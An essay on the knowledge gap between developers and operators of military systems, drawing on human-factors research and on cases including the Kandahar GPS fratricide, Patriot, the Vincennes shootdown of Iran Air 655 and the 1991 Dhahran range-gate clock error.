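# The knowledge gap between the developers and the operators of complex military systems

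## What developers know and what operators know

The developers and operators of a complex military system know different things about it. Developers are the people in companies or government who specify, design, program or test the system before it enters service. They know its logic and the conditions under which they tested it. Operators are the soldiers, sailors, pilots and analysts who use it on duty. They know the time pressure they work under, the procedures they improvise and the enemy they face. Human-factors researchers, who study how people and equipment work together, attribute a range of failures to this difference in knowledge, from devices that soldiers stop using to fratricide, the mistaken killing of one's own or allied forces.

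A handheld GPS receiver illustrates the problem. On 5 December 2001, American Special Forces and Afghan fighters under Hamid Karzai held a position at Shawali Kowt, north of Kandahar. An Air Force controller there was using a Precision Lightweight GPS Receiver to call in strikes on the Taliban. Loeb (2002) reported in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* that the controller had already calculated a target position in minutes and seconds for a Navy jet. He then recalculated it in decimal degrees, the format that the crew of an approaching B-52 needed, and had recorded the result when the battery died. After he changed the battery, the receiver came back on showing its own location. He passed those coordinates to the bomber, and a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb landed on the command post.

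Three American soldiers died, but the number of Afghan dead is less certain. The *Defense Department Report, December 5* gave five. *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*, in the Los Angeles Times, put the figure at about 25, based on interviews with local fighters and Karzai's brother, and Frontline's *friendly fire* gives at least 23. The higher figures are more credible because they come from people close to the dead, and a Central Command spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that he had no reason to challenge them.

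The explanation of the cause comes from anonymous defence officials, and the published versions differ. Loeb's source said that the controller did not realise how the receiver would restart, while Stars and Stripes, in *It was the mission of a lifetime*, wrote that he forgot. Only the first is a gap in knowledge, and a better briefing might not have prevented a lapse of memory under fire. In either case, the wrong coordinates would have been hard to spot. The battalion commander told Frontline that the bomb fell about two kilometres short of a target to the south, a difference of roughly 0.02 of a degree of latitude.

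The official in Loeb's account called the incident a sign of a serious training problem, because troops need to know what their equipment does after a battery change. Operators learn how a system behaves in routine use, but much less about how it behaves in other conditions. Developers, in turn, do not know how people will use the system in the field. A receiver that starts up on its own position is right for a lost patrol, but dangerous for someone who reads target positions to aircraft, in two formats, under time pressure. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the designers ever considered that user.

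### The designer's model and the user's model

A mental model is a person's working picture of what a system does and why. In *Cognitive Engineering* (1986), Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote that these models guide much of human behaviour even though they are incomplete and inaccurate. He distinguished the Design Model, the designer's conception of the system, from the User's Model, the user's conception of it. Between them is the System Image, his term for the physical system, with its knobs, displays and error messages, together with its manuals and instructions.

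The user never sees the Design Model and has to build a picture from the System Image alone, so anything the designer knows that the image omits is lost to the user. Norman's own refrigerator had one control labelled "freezer" and another labelled "fresh food", which suggested two independent cooling systems. He suspected that there was only one cooling mechanism and one thermostat, and that the second control divided the cold air. Any change took 24 hours to show its effect, so he could hardly find out by experimenting. The receiver in Afghanistan posed a similar difficulty in a few seconds. It displayed a position but not whose position it was, which the controller had to know from somewhere else.

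Norman added that a good model of the system probably matters only while people are learning it or dealing with trouble, and that experts can usually manage without one. A military crew can therefore perform well for months with a poor model, and neither the crew nor its commander has any reason to notice. This makes a long period of smooth service weak evidence that operators understand the system.

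He also put the main burden on the designer, partly because people do not always read documentation. Loeb's official favoured training instead. The two remedies are compatible, but different people pay for them. Norman went further in a later essay, *Design as Communication*. Following the semiotician Clarisse de Souza, he argued that users need the designer's reasons as well as the methods. Someone who has only memorised steps cannot work out new ones when the situation changes.

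The scheme also covers the developers' gap, though less fully. Norman remarked that designers work from a picture of a "typical user", and that design becomes far harder, perhaps impossible, when a tool serves many users with many purposes. A military receiver is such a tool. If the designer's picture of the user is wrong, the device may be clear and consistent but unsuited to the people who operate it.

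### The people in between

Norman's diagram has one designer and one user. In a military programme the two may never meet, and what each knows passes through several other people, who all have to choose what to pass on.

Requirements staff turn operators' experience into statements that a company can build to. Hebeler, McKneely and Rigsbee (2012), in *The Application of Human-Systems Integration*, describe this work for a successor to the handheld GPS receiver that the American military then used. Their team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory interviewed 99 service members, usually in small groups for about 90 minutes, and rated each requirement from critical to marginal. They heard things that no specification would contain, such as that drivers left the receiver in the vehicle because the special cables linking it to the unit-tracking computer often broke when someone reconnected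 them. The team also wrote 25 scenarios, which preserve more of the circumstances than a ranked list, but had the time and funding to build its prototype around only one.

The contractor passes on the design, including assumptions that came with parts reused from older products. Testers pass on a record of how the system performed under the conditions they tried. The most relevant part of that record comes from the operational test, a trial with typical users under realistic conditions. Manual writers reduce the design to procedures and tend to leave out the reasons. Trainers teach what they can in the hours available. Commanders decide how the unit will use the system, and crews follow their example.

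Information can reach any of these people and go no further. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives an inside account from the history of Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, which entered service in 1984. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had followed the system for more than 35 years. In 1992 he warned both system developers and training developers against relying on its automatic mode, but by his account the warning had no effect. Later operational tests produced some of the kinds of incident he feared, and the Army did not act on those either. The Army ignored Hawley's advice, which may colour his account. However, his warning was in writing, and he reports that a senior member of the Army's investigating team read it after the shootdowns of 2003 and said that it had predicted them.

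### From operating to supervising

Automation widens the gap because it changes the operator's job. Instead of doing the task by hand, the operator watches an automated process and steps in when it goes wrong, an arrangement called supervisory control. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes this shift in air defence and reproduces a ten-step scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the operator. The lower-middle steps cover decision-support systems, which gather, rank or recommend options while a person formally decides. Further up, the computer carries out its own suggestion if the operator approves, and one step above that, it gives the operator a limited time to veto the suggestion.

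Patriot's two modes fall on either side of that line. In semi-automatic mode the system does not fire until an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, though the screens and the crew may be the same. Acting as if the system were in one mode when it is in another is called mode confusion. The controller with the restarted receiver made a closely related mistake.

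*Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, 2023) defines automation bias as a tendency to favour information from automated systems over information from other sources. This definition is slightly too broad, since a radar is often more reliable than a tired lookout. Favouring the machine is a bias only when the operator gives its advice more weight than the evidence warrants. Automation bias leads to omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which the operator acts on wrong advice from the machine.

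Automation complacency is a problem of attention more than belief, in which operators check a system too little because it usually works. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) cites the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation failed. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. The paper also cites paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

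Both crews lacked calibrated trust, which is trust that rises and falls with the system's actual reliability in the situation at hand. An air-defence computer may deserve a good deal of trust against a ballistic missile and very little in a sky full of friendly aircraft. An operator who trusts it moderately in both cases trusts it too little against the missile and too much among friendly aircraft. To avoid these errors, the operator has to know where reliability drops. Developers and testers are the people most likely to have that information before the first accident.

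### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The most familiar way of sorting these failures comes from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997), which distinguishes use, misuse, disuse and abuse. *Use* means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can show up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect of automation that would have helped; *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) defines it as under-use. Designers and managers commit *abuse* when they automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation.

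In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Patriot crews switched the system to automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles because such engagements are too fast and complex for a person to conduct step by step. The number of missiles the system destroyed is still disputed.

Patriot's apparent success led to its misuse. Hawley writes that the Army came home confident in the system, grew complacent and trusted its automatic mode too much, despite reports of near-fratricides during the war. In 2003 Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft.

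The handheld receiver is an example of disuse, although it is hardly automation in the strict sense. Most of the users whom Hebeler and colleagues interviewed did not know everything their military receiver could do. Many found it bulky and difficult, and troops regularly bought commercial receivers instead. Interviewees said that people ignore a device once it has frustrated them too often. The troops' choice was reasonable on an ordinary day, but it could put them at risk against an enemy able to jam signals, when a secure military signal matters most.

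The origin of Patriot's automatic mode comes close to abuse. An engineer at the prime contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the engagement logic from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system of the early 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where a high tolerance for error made sense. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft that are harder to classify and may be friendly. The adapted mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. Including it had some rationale, since planners could imagine Cold War attacks in which it would be useful. The first instructions told units not to use it, but the mode stayed in the system after that caution had faded.

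Parasuraman and Riley observe that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. An investigator who begins with the operator's mistake may therefore overlook an earlier decision by designers or managers that contributed to it.

### Bainbridge's irony

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better automation does not make the operator's job easier in the way one would expect. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator the rest, which consists largely of cases they could not foresee or reduce to rules. The operator must also monitor a process that hardly ever fails, which people do badly over long periods, and take over when it does fail, when the task is hardest. Because the machine now does the routine work, the operator no longer gets the practice that would have prepared them for that moment. Operators of a very reliable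 system may therefore need more training than operators of an unreliable one.

Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial process control. Her reasoning applies to air defence if the work is similar enough, and Hawley and colleagues treat it as the same kind of work, in which operators read displays, make decisions and adjust a process they do not touch directly. Hawley and colleagues find two kinds of problem in supervisory control, skill decay and the loss of situational awareness. They define situational awareness as perceiving what is going on, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. Patriot fits the pattern closely. Its algorithms handled ambiguous tracks poorly, and the crew had to deal with those, provided it had the time and expertise. After 1991 the Army staffed the system with less experienced crews and cut their training.

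None of this is an argument for returning to manual control, because Hawley and colleagues considered modern air defence too fast and complex to manage without extensive automation. In 2005 they still looked to system design, job aids, selection and training to make the supervisor effective. In 2017 Hawley was less hopeful. He was no longer sure what an adequately trained supervisor would look like, and he thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

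## How operators' experience gets into a design, and how it is lost

If training cannot turn people into reliable supervisors of every complex system, designers have to build systems that are easier to supervise. To do that, they need to learn how operators work while the design can still change. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that American military programmes usually learn this too late, and that the delay makes accidents more likely. His argument starts with how the military buys software.

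### The waterfall model, stage by stage

Military software typically follows the waterfall model, a sequence of fixed stages, each of which begins once the previous one is complete. Suppose a warship's crew would benefit from an arrow beside each aircraft on the radar display, showing whether the aircraft is climbing or descending. The crew's chance of getting this feature shrinks with each stage.

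While government staff and the contractor are writing the requirements, they can require the arrow by adding one sentence. They learn about operators' experience mainly from officers who represent the service, and some of those officers have never used a comparable system in action.

Once design begins, engineers decide which tasks the software takes over, what data pass between its parts and what appears on each screen. Adding a symbol such as an arrow to a screen now means removing something else. Operators may review documents or a mock-up, but few people can tell from a written specification what a display will be like to read in combat. Programmers then write code to the agreed specification with little involvement from operators, and a late request means changing the contract as well as the software.

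Typical users first work with the whole system in testing, and they may notice within an hour that the arrow is missing. By then the programme has spent its money on the existing design. Hawley, the psychologist who warned the Army about Patriot, wrote that most of the freedom to rethink a concept has gone by this point. After deployment, crews can still report the problem, but the cheapest responses are a warning in the manual, an extra hour of training or a workaround the crew invents.

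A 2010 National Research Council report, which Ding cites, found that end users of defence information technology often took part "too little and too late". Ding also cites a 1984 study of military aviation mishaps that placed 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions in the concept stage. Because the study is old and concerns aircraft, its figure is only a rough guide to software. If it is approximately right, operators often join a programme after most of the decisions that affect their safety have been made.

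The model has defenders because fixed requirements let a government hold a contractor to a price and give testers something to test against. Some Defense Department project managers also believe that strict requirements make software safer. Ding accepts that a fixed sequence may suit hardware, whose faults are easier to predict, but he thinks the model survives in software largely because established contractors hold profitable contracts built around it and senior procurement officials learned their trade with it.

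### Three routes to an accident

In his software development lifecycle theory, Ding argues that accidents become more likely when operators can comment only near the end of development, and he describes three ways this happens.

Poor interfaces are the most visible result of leaving operators' experience out of a design. Designers who have not watched crews work can build a display that meets every requirement and still confuses the crew. Hawley told Ding that an insect landing on one early Patriot interface could have changed its settings, and that the Army fielded the interface because it had already spent the money. Ding therefore says software has failed when it does not meet its users' needs, even if the code did exactly what the specification required. Accident investigators who count only departures from the specification as software failures, as the Navy did after the destroyer USS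 John S. McCain hit a tanker in 2017, can clear the software and blame the crew.

Other hazards stay undiscovered because developers do not know how crews will use the system. In 1991, for example, a Patriot battery had been running for longer without a restart than its developers had expected when it failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran.

The remaining hazards are discovered too late to fix. Testers or crews report a problem and learn that a new design would cost too much or take too long. These hazards are the easiest to attribute to the waterfall model after an accident, because somebody wrote the problem down beforehand. Undiscovered hazards are much harder to attribute to it, because an investigator has to show that earlier contact with operators would have revealed them. Ding concedes that operators cannot foresee every use of a system either.

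### Two older theories

Scholars have usually explained military accidents with one of two other theories. One is the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accidents theory, which concerns systems that are both complex (their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee) and tightly coupled (a small fault spreads before anyone can stop it). Such systems need central authority because they are tightly coupled, but because they are complex they also need people on the spot who understand them and can improvise. An organisation cannot fully satisfy both demands, so some accidents are unavoidable. Ding's example is a 1979 false warning of a Soviet nuclear attack, which arose when training data entered a warning computer just as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed.

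The theory of high reliability organisations is more optimistic. Its proponents studied organisations with good safety records, including the crews of American nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and credit those records to experienced operators, a habit of learning from failures, and a willingness to give authority to whoever knows most about the problem at hand.

| Theory | Where the main causes lie | What an investigator should find | Main remedy |
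|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | The complexity and tight coupling of the system | A new combination of events that nobody could reasonably have predicted | Simpler systems with more slack |
| High reliability organisations | The skill, training and culture of the unit | Operators who lacked experience or did not challenge a wrong report | Better training and more authority for experienced operators |
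| Software development lifecycle | Decisions by contractors and procurement officials, often years earlier | A predictable problem that operators could not raise in time, or raised in vain | Earlier and repeated contact between operators and developers |

A single accident can fit all three theories, so Ding applies two tests. He looks for evidence that only his own theory predicts, such as a known flaw that more training could not have fixed. He also asks whether the development process created the conditions that the other theories describe. The second test favors his theory, since almost any confusing system or badly prepared crew can be linked to some earlier procurement decision.

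### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both civilian and military traffic. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and matches weapons to targets. The crew mistook the Airbus airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, according to the official report quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

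Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry reported in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The ship's data tapes showed that the airliner climbed continuously and that Aegis recorded its altitude correctly. Yet shortly before the captain fired, the operator who coordinated tactical information began reporting over the internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. Three others on watch also believed it was descending.

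An aircraft's altitude appeared as a number on the operators' consoles, but the large screens in front of the captain could not show live altitude. To learn whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare readings taken at different times, in his head or on paper.

Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that developed Aegis, had objected to this more than ten years earlier. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system before working at RCA in the mid-1970s. He told Ding in 2023 that he had pressed for an indicator of how fast altitude was changing, until he was "literally screaming" at his boss. RCA developed the software on the waterfall model. By Jaffe's account, after the company sent the Navy its requirements document, the Navy came back for one meeting of a few hours.

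Jaffe's managers resisted because display space was short, more data might overload the crew, and the width of the radar beam could make the calculated rate misleading. His supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for such an indicator. Jaffe saw this as the root of the problem, because the Navy's comments came from senior officers on the project staff who had no operational experience with these systems. Although he was a former operator on the design team, his experience did not count as a requirement.

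Jaffe gave this account almost fifty years after the dispute, and it flatters him, but a document from August 1988 supports its substance. After visiting an Aegis mock-up, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. He also wanted more work on the displays so that a captain could separate crucial information from the rest.

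The indicator might not have saved the airliner. In his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense report, Crowe doubted that the correct altitude alone would have been decisive, given the other uncertainties and the lack of time. But General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Rogers also knew that the aircraft was closing on his ship and had not answered repeated warnings, and his crew had told him it was an F-14.

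That identification involved another weakness in the equipment. Military aircraft carry transponders that reply to coded radio signals, and the ship briefly received the kind of reply its crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had aimed his interrogator at the Bandar Abbas area, and it did not follow the airliner as it flew away unless he moved the aim by hand. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) quotes Fogarty's conclusion that the operator left the aim in place for almost 90 seconds, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. This is at least as good an example of a hazardous interface as the missing indicator, because a hurried user would expect the interrogator to follow the aircraft he had selected.

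### The disputed track numbers

Captain Rogers gave his own explanation for the reports of descent. Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force officer who wrote her thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, interviewed him and compared his version with the published data.

American and allied ships in the area shared their radar contacts over a data link, and each contact carried a four-digit track number. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, reported the same aircraft as 4131. Aegis merged the two tracks under 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting the crew. A destroyer in the Gulf of Oman then happened to give 4474 to a Navy A-6 attack aircraft. By Rogers' account, he asked what 4474 was doing, and someone typed in the old number and read out the movements of the A-6, which was descending and accelerating about 100 miles away.

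The U.S. Department of Defense report confirms parts of this. Its timeline shows a British warship transmitting 4474 as a friendly aircraft about three minutes before the missiles hit, and a fire-control console selecting that track for five seconds in the following minute. The evidence linking this to the reports of descent is weaker. Rogers had an obvious interest in blaming the software rather than his crew. The operator who kept reporting a descent also recalled that the number had changed to 4131 while the airliner was still more than 30 miles away, so he is less likely to have been reading the A-6's data. Fogarty suggested a simpler possibility, that someone mistook the falling range figures for altitude.

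A normal accidents theorist can treat the reassigned track numbers as a freak interaction between ships far apart. Ding replies that the danger of reassigning numbers automatically was already well known, and that the developers should at least have included an alert. If the crew instead confused range and altitude, he blames the missing indicator. Both replies are reasonable, but his theory fits either account, so the dispute cannot count as evidence for it.

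### Stress, expectation and inexperience

The official explanation put more weight on the crew. The Navy sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist to find out why witnesses' recollections differed from the tapes. They suggested that stress and a fixed expectation had distorted what the tactical information coordinator perceived, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July, Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and a momentary signal seemed to confirm the fear. After that, the coordinator may have interpreted new data to fit the attack he expected.

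This is plausible, but the experts arrived after the formal hearing had closed and were explaining a discrepancy the investigators could not otherwise resolve. Dotterway thought stress mattered less than the failure to tell two aircraft apart. Expectation and poor design can also work together, because a person who expects an attack is more likely to misread a bare number than an arrow pointing upwards.

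The evidence for inexperience is better. Rogers had moved his most trusted air-defence officer to a seat beside him, and a less experienced man with only on-the-job training took over as the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator. The tapes show that when the system prompted him to select a weapon, he pressed other buttons several times before finding the one for the missile. A trainer would blame his lack of practice, while a designer would ask why the prompt did not lead him to the right button. The trusted officer did no better on the central question of whether the aircraft was descending. He passed on reports that it was without checking the console in front of him, which showed it climbing. He said afterwards that he had no reason to doubt the people he worked with.

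The frigate Sides is a rough comparison. She was less than 20 miles away, had no Aegis system and tracked the same aircraft. Her captain judged it no threat because of its course, the absence of radar emissions and past experience, and some of her crew took it for a civilian flight. This favours the high reliability theory, since good judgement did more than advanced equipment. However, the Sides was not in the gun battle, and the airliner was not flying straight at her. Her captain also later regretted not pressing for another check of the aircraft's identity. Aboard the Vincennes, one officer stood up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, but Rogers only raised a hand to acknowledge him and carried on.

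On balance, the case supports a modest version of Ding's theory. Years before the accident, RCA and the Navy chose displays that made a fatal misreading easier, after very little contact with people who would use them in combat. The record does not establish that better displays would have prevented the shootdown, partly because investigators seldom collect such evidence. Ding counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the 153-page official report and none to RCA. An expert on military accidents told him that operators usually staff investigation boards and prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials.

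### Kessel Run and the Kabul airlift

Ding's other two accidents, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the McCain collision, also involved waterfall development. But most military software of the period was developed this way, so most accidents would probably involve it even if it were harmless. Supporting the theory also requires cases in which developers worked differently, and Ding offers one.

Kessel Run is a US Air Force organisation that writes its own software in short cycles, with frequent testing and comments from users. In August 2021 its planning tool scheduled flights in and out of Kabul airport as the United States evacuated more than 120,000 people. The operation involved 2,627 flights over 17 days. This was more than the tool could handle, and it began to load only intermittently. Within 12 hours the team had added computing capacity and made the display of missions more compact.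 Engineers tried out the changes on a separate copy of the system while liaison officers, some of them on the ground, asked users what they needed.

In 2006 Lockheed Martin won the contract for the programme that Kessel Run later replaced. According to Ding, the programme's developers still had little contact with users a decade after the government had set the requirements. Brian Beachkofski, who led Kessel Run during the airlift, told Ding that such a quick repair would have been impossible if users had first seen the software at a single large release.

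Ding acknowledges that the case covers only one mission and offers no record of safety over years of service. A failure might have meant that an aircraft took off without refuelling support and had to land in a country that would not accept its passengers, whereas a weapon that fails might pick the wrong target. He also doubts that continuous updates without a full specification would suit nuclear command and control. Much of the praise comes from the Air Force and from people who worked at Kessel Run, and the tool did fail under load. The case shows that close contact with users speeds up repairs, but it is weaker evidence that such contact prevents accidents, because an air-defence crew with a minute to decide cannot wait 12 hours for a correction.

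### Bringing operators in earlier

Human systems integration is the formal method for including operators from the start. It treats the people who will run and maintain a system as part of that system. Besides listing what the equipment must do, planners estimate how many people the system will need, what skills and training they must have, how much work each can handle and how they might hurt themselves or others. Designers can then make trade-offs among these requirements and limits. If a display would take months to learn, for example, they can simplify it before anyone builds it, or accept a longer training course.

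The psychologist Richard Pew told Congress in his testimony about the Vincennes that programmes decide what to automate when they define the basic architecture, so they need to study at that stage how operators will perform. In the U.S. Department of Defense report, Crist proposed that battle simulations include measures of human performance, so that the Navy could see what overload and stress did to a crew.

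Projects do not always consult the specialists available to them, as when the Navy modernised the McCain's navigation system without asking its own human factors experts. Good research can also exceed the budget, as it did for the Johns Hopkins team that worked on the GPS receiver.

A more direct approach is to put engineers beside users, as Kessel Run did through its liaison officers, so that fewer people summarise what operators know before it reaches the engineers. An engineer who watches a shift sees the notes taped to a screen and the alarms that everyone silences, which crews may not think to mention in an interview. One officer on the Vincennes, for example, reportedly stuck notes on his display.

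Engineers who work beside users have blind spots too. They learn the habits of one unit, often in peacetime, and may build those habits into software for everyone. Users also tend to ask for fixes to daily annoyances, while the most serious hazards may be ones they have never encountered. Jaffe's case also shows that someone who brings operators' experience into the company still needs the authority to change the design.

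### Fast development in 2025

Ding recommends early and repeated contact with operators. Defence officials often present the same methods as a way to deliver equipment faster, and he warns that they usually value them more for efficiency than for safety. Developers can work quickly without learning much from operators. Two American projects from 2025 show how hard it is to judge whether fast, iterative development is safer.

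The first is a series of Navy trials of autonomous boats in California. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel at Channel Islands Harbor when the vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561*. People familiar with the matter told Reuters reporter David Jeans that the towed vessel came from BlackSea Technologies. The following month, a boat made by Saronic stalled during another test. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a BlackSea boat hit the stalled boat and ran over its deck.

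The cause of the capsizing remains unclear. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* attributes it to a person who sent an inadvertent command. The Navy also spoke of an inadvertent command, but did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a human or a technical fault had produced it. If a person sent it, designers might ask why the vessel would accept a command to accelerate while under tow, which would fit Ding's point about interfaces. Trials are supposed to expose faults, although the fault in this one endangered a man in another boat. Without a public account of how the companies developed the boats or whom they consulted, the accidents are not evidence for or against Ding's theory.

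The second project, Next Generation Command and Control, is better documented. It is a US Army platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through shared data. On 18 July 2025, the Army announced the prototype agreement with a team led by the defence company Anduril (*Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025). Anduril said it had a prototype working in a field test eight weeks after winning the contract (BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

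In a memo dated 5 September, the Army's own chief technology officer warned that the prototype had critical security deficiencies. Reuters reporter Mike Stone quotes the memo: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". The officer advised the Army to treat the prototype as a "very high risk" because an adversary might gain lasting access. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the Army, which is responsible for the programme, replied that it had mitigated the risks. According to *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, a digest of press coverage by Particle.news, the Army's chief information officer said most problems took days or weeks to resolve.

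The memo partly supports iterative development. A reviewer found the flaws seven weeks after the announcement, when changes were still comparatively cheap. In a waterfall programme, a similar review might have come near the end. But soldiers did not find the flaws and were unlikely to, because an intruder who leaves no trace does not inconvenience them as a slow map or a confusing menu would. Frequent comments from operators therefore cannot replace specialists who look for hazards that operators never see. The missing record of users' activity was also a loss to the developers, since such records can show how people use a system when no engineer is watching.

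By July 2026 the Army was satisfied enough to expand the programme. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) says that soldiers in two divisions had used the platform in realistic exercises and that companies had improved it along the way, but it reports no measure of errors or safety. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that Army leaders have since said cybersecurity shaped the platform from the beginning, which is difficult to reconcile with the memo. One division's commander called the system "functional but not optimized" and expected to spend the next year refining how his soldiers fight with it. The Army now plans to deliver new software to units as it becomes ready. Developers will be able to act on soldiers' complaints sooner, but each update may also change how the system behaves, and soldiers will have to learn about those changes before they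 rely on it.

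## How a system's limits are passed on to its operators

When developers update a system such as the Army's new command platform, someone has to tell the soldiers what has changed. Someone also has to tell them about the system's limits, whether developers knew of these before delivery or discovered them later. A manual has room for the most detail, but its writers have to foresee what a crew will need, and few people open it in an emergency. A warning notice can reach units quickly, but it has to be short, and its writer has to guess what readers already know. Operators look at displays constantly, yet an indicator is of little use to someone who never learned what it means. Alarms interrupt people who are looking elsewhere, but operators start to ignore them if they go off too often. Contractors can also send instructors, who answer questions. After the instructors leave, later crews learn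 from colleagues and pick up their mistakes.

Investigators have reconstructed two accidents in enough detail to show how such information gets lost. One involved a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia in 1991, and the other an American destroyer near Singapore in 2017.

### The clock at Dhahran

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers and wounded another 97 people when it hit the soldiers' barracks at Dhahran on 25 February 1991, and no Patriot missile was in the air to intercept it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), traces the failure to the way the system's computer kept time.

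Once Patriot's radar has picked up an object that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next. The system then processes signals only from the range gate, a small area around that point. If the object appears inside the gate, the system treats it as a Scud and keeps tracking it.

The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from when the crew switched the system on and stored the count as a whole number. Before using the count, the computer had to convert it to a number with a fraction. Its registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, had room for only 24 bits.

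One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. In binary it is 0.0001100110011..., repeating forever, so a computer has to cut it off somewhere. If the computer keeps 23 digits after the point, its stored value for a tenth of a second is too small by about 0.000000095 of a second. This error recurs in the same direction with every tick of the clock, so it adds up for as long as the system runs. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the total is 0.3433 seconds, which matches the GAO's figure.

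| Hours without a restart | Ticks of the clock | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 0.0034 | 7 | 3% |
| 8 | 288,000 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 1,728,000 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The errors and distances come from the GAO. The last column assumes that the gate is 275 metres deep, because a shift of 55 metres was 20 per cent of its depth. A correctly placed gate is centred on the missile, so a shift of more than 50 per cent leaves the missile outside the area the radar searches. At Dhahran the gate was off by two and a half times its depth. These distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that the GAO gives for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres,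 which would still put the missile far outside the gate.

The clock was accurate enough for the use its developers planned. They designed Patriot to fight Soviet aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour in Europe, and expected crews to operate it for only a few hours in one place to avoid detection. After eight hours, the clock error would shift the calculated position of an aircraft at that speed by about 18 metres. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced missiles flying two and a half times as fast.

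### The warning of 21 February

The Army learned of the problem from Israel two weeks before the attack. Patriot had no built-in data recorder. American commanders had portable recorders but chose not to use them because they feared that one might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February their data reached the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software. The data showed that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of continuous running.

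Officials in Huntsville thought the Israeli case was unusual because they assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They still confirmed the error and released corrected software on 16 February. They did not work out how long a battery could run before it became useless, although the shift grows in proportion to time, so a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours implies 50 per cent after 20 hours.

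On 21 February the office sent Patriot users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and offset the target, and that a software change was on its way. It did not specify a number of hours. Officials told the GAO that they had presumed no crew would run a battery long enough to lose its targets, so they saw no need for more detailed guidance. An engineer who pictures a battery moving every few hours would consider 20 hours very long, but a crew guarding an air base round the clock could take the phrase to mean weeks.

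The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived, so its crew had last switched it on around the time of the message or earlier. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. A restart at any point in the last 20 hours would have kept the missile inside the gate and given the battery a chance to fire, though it might still have missed, given the doubts about how many Scuds Patriot destroyed. The GAO does not record whether the crew read the message.

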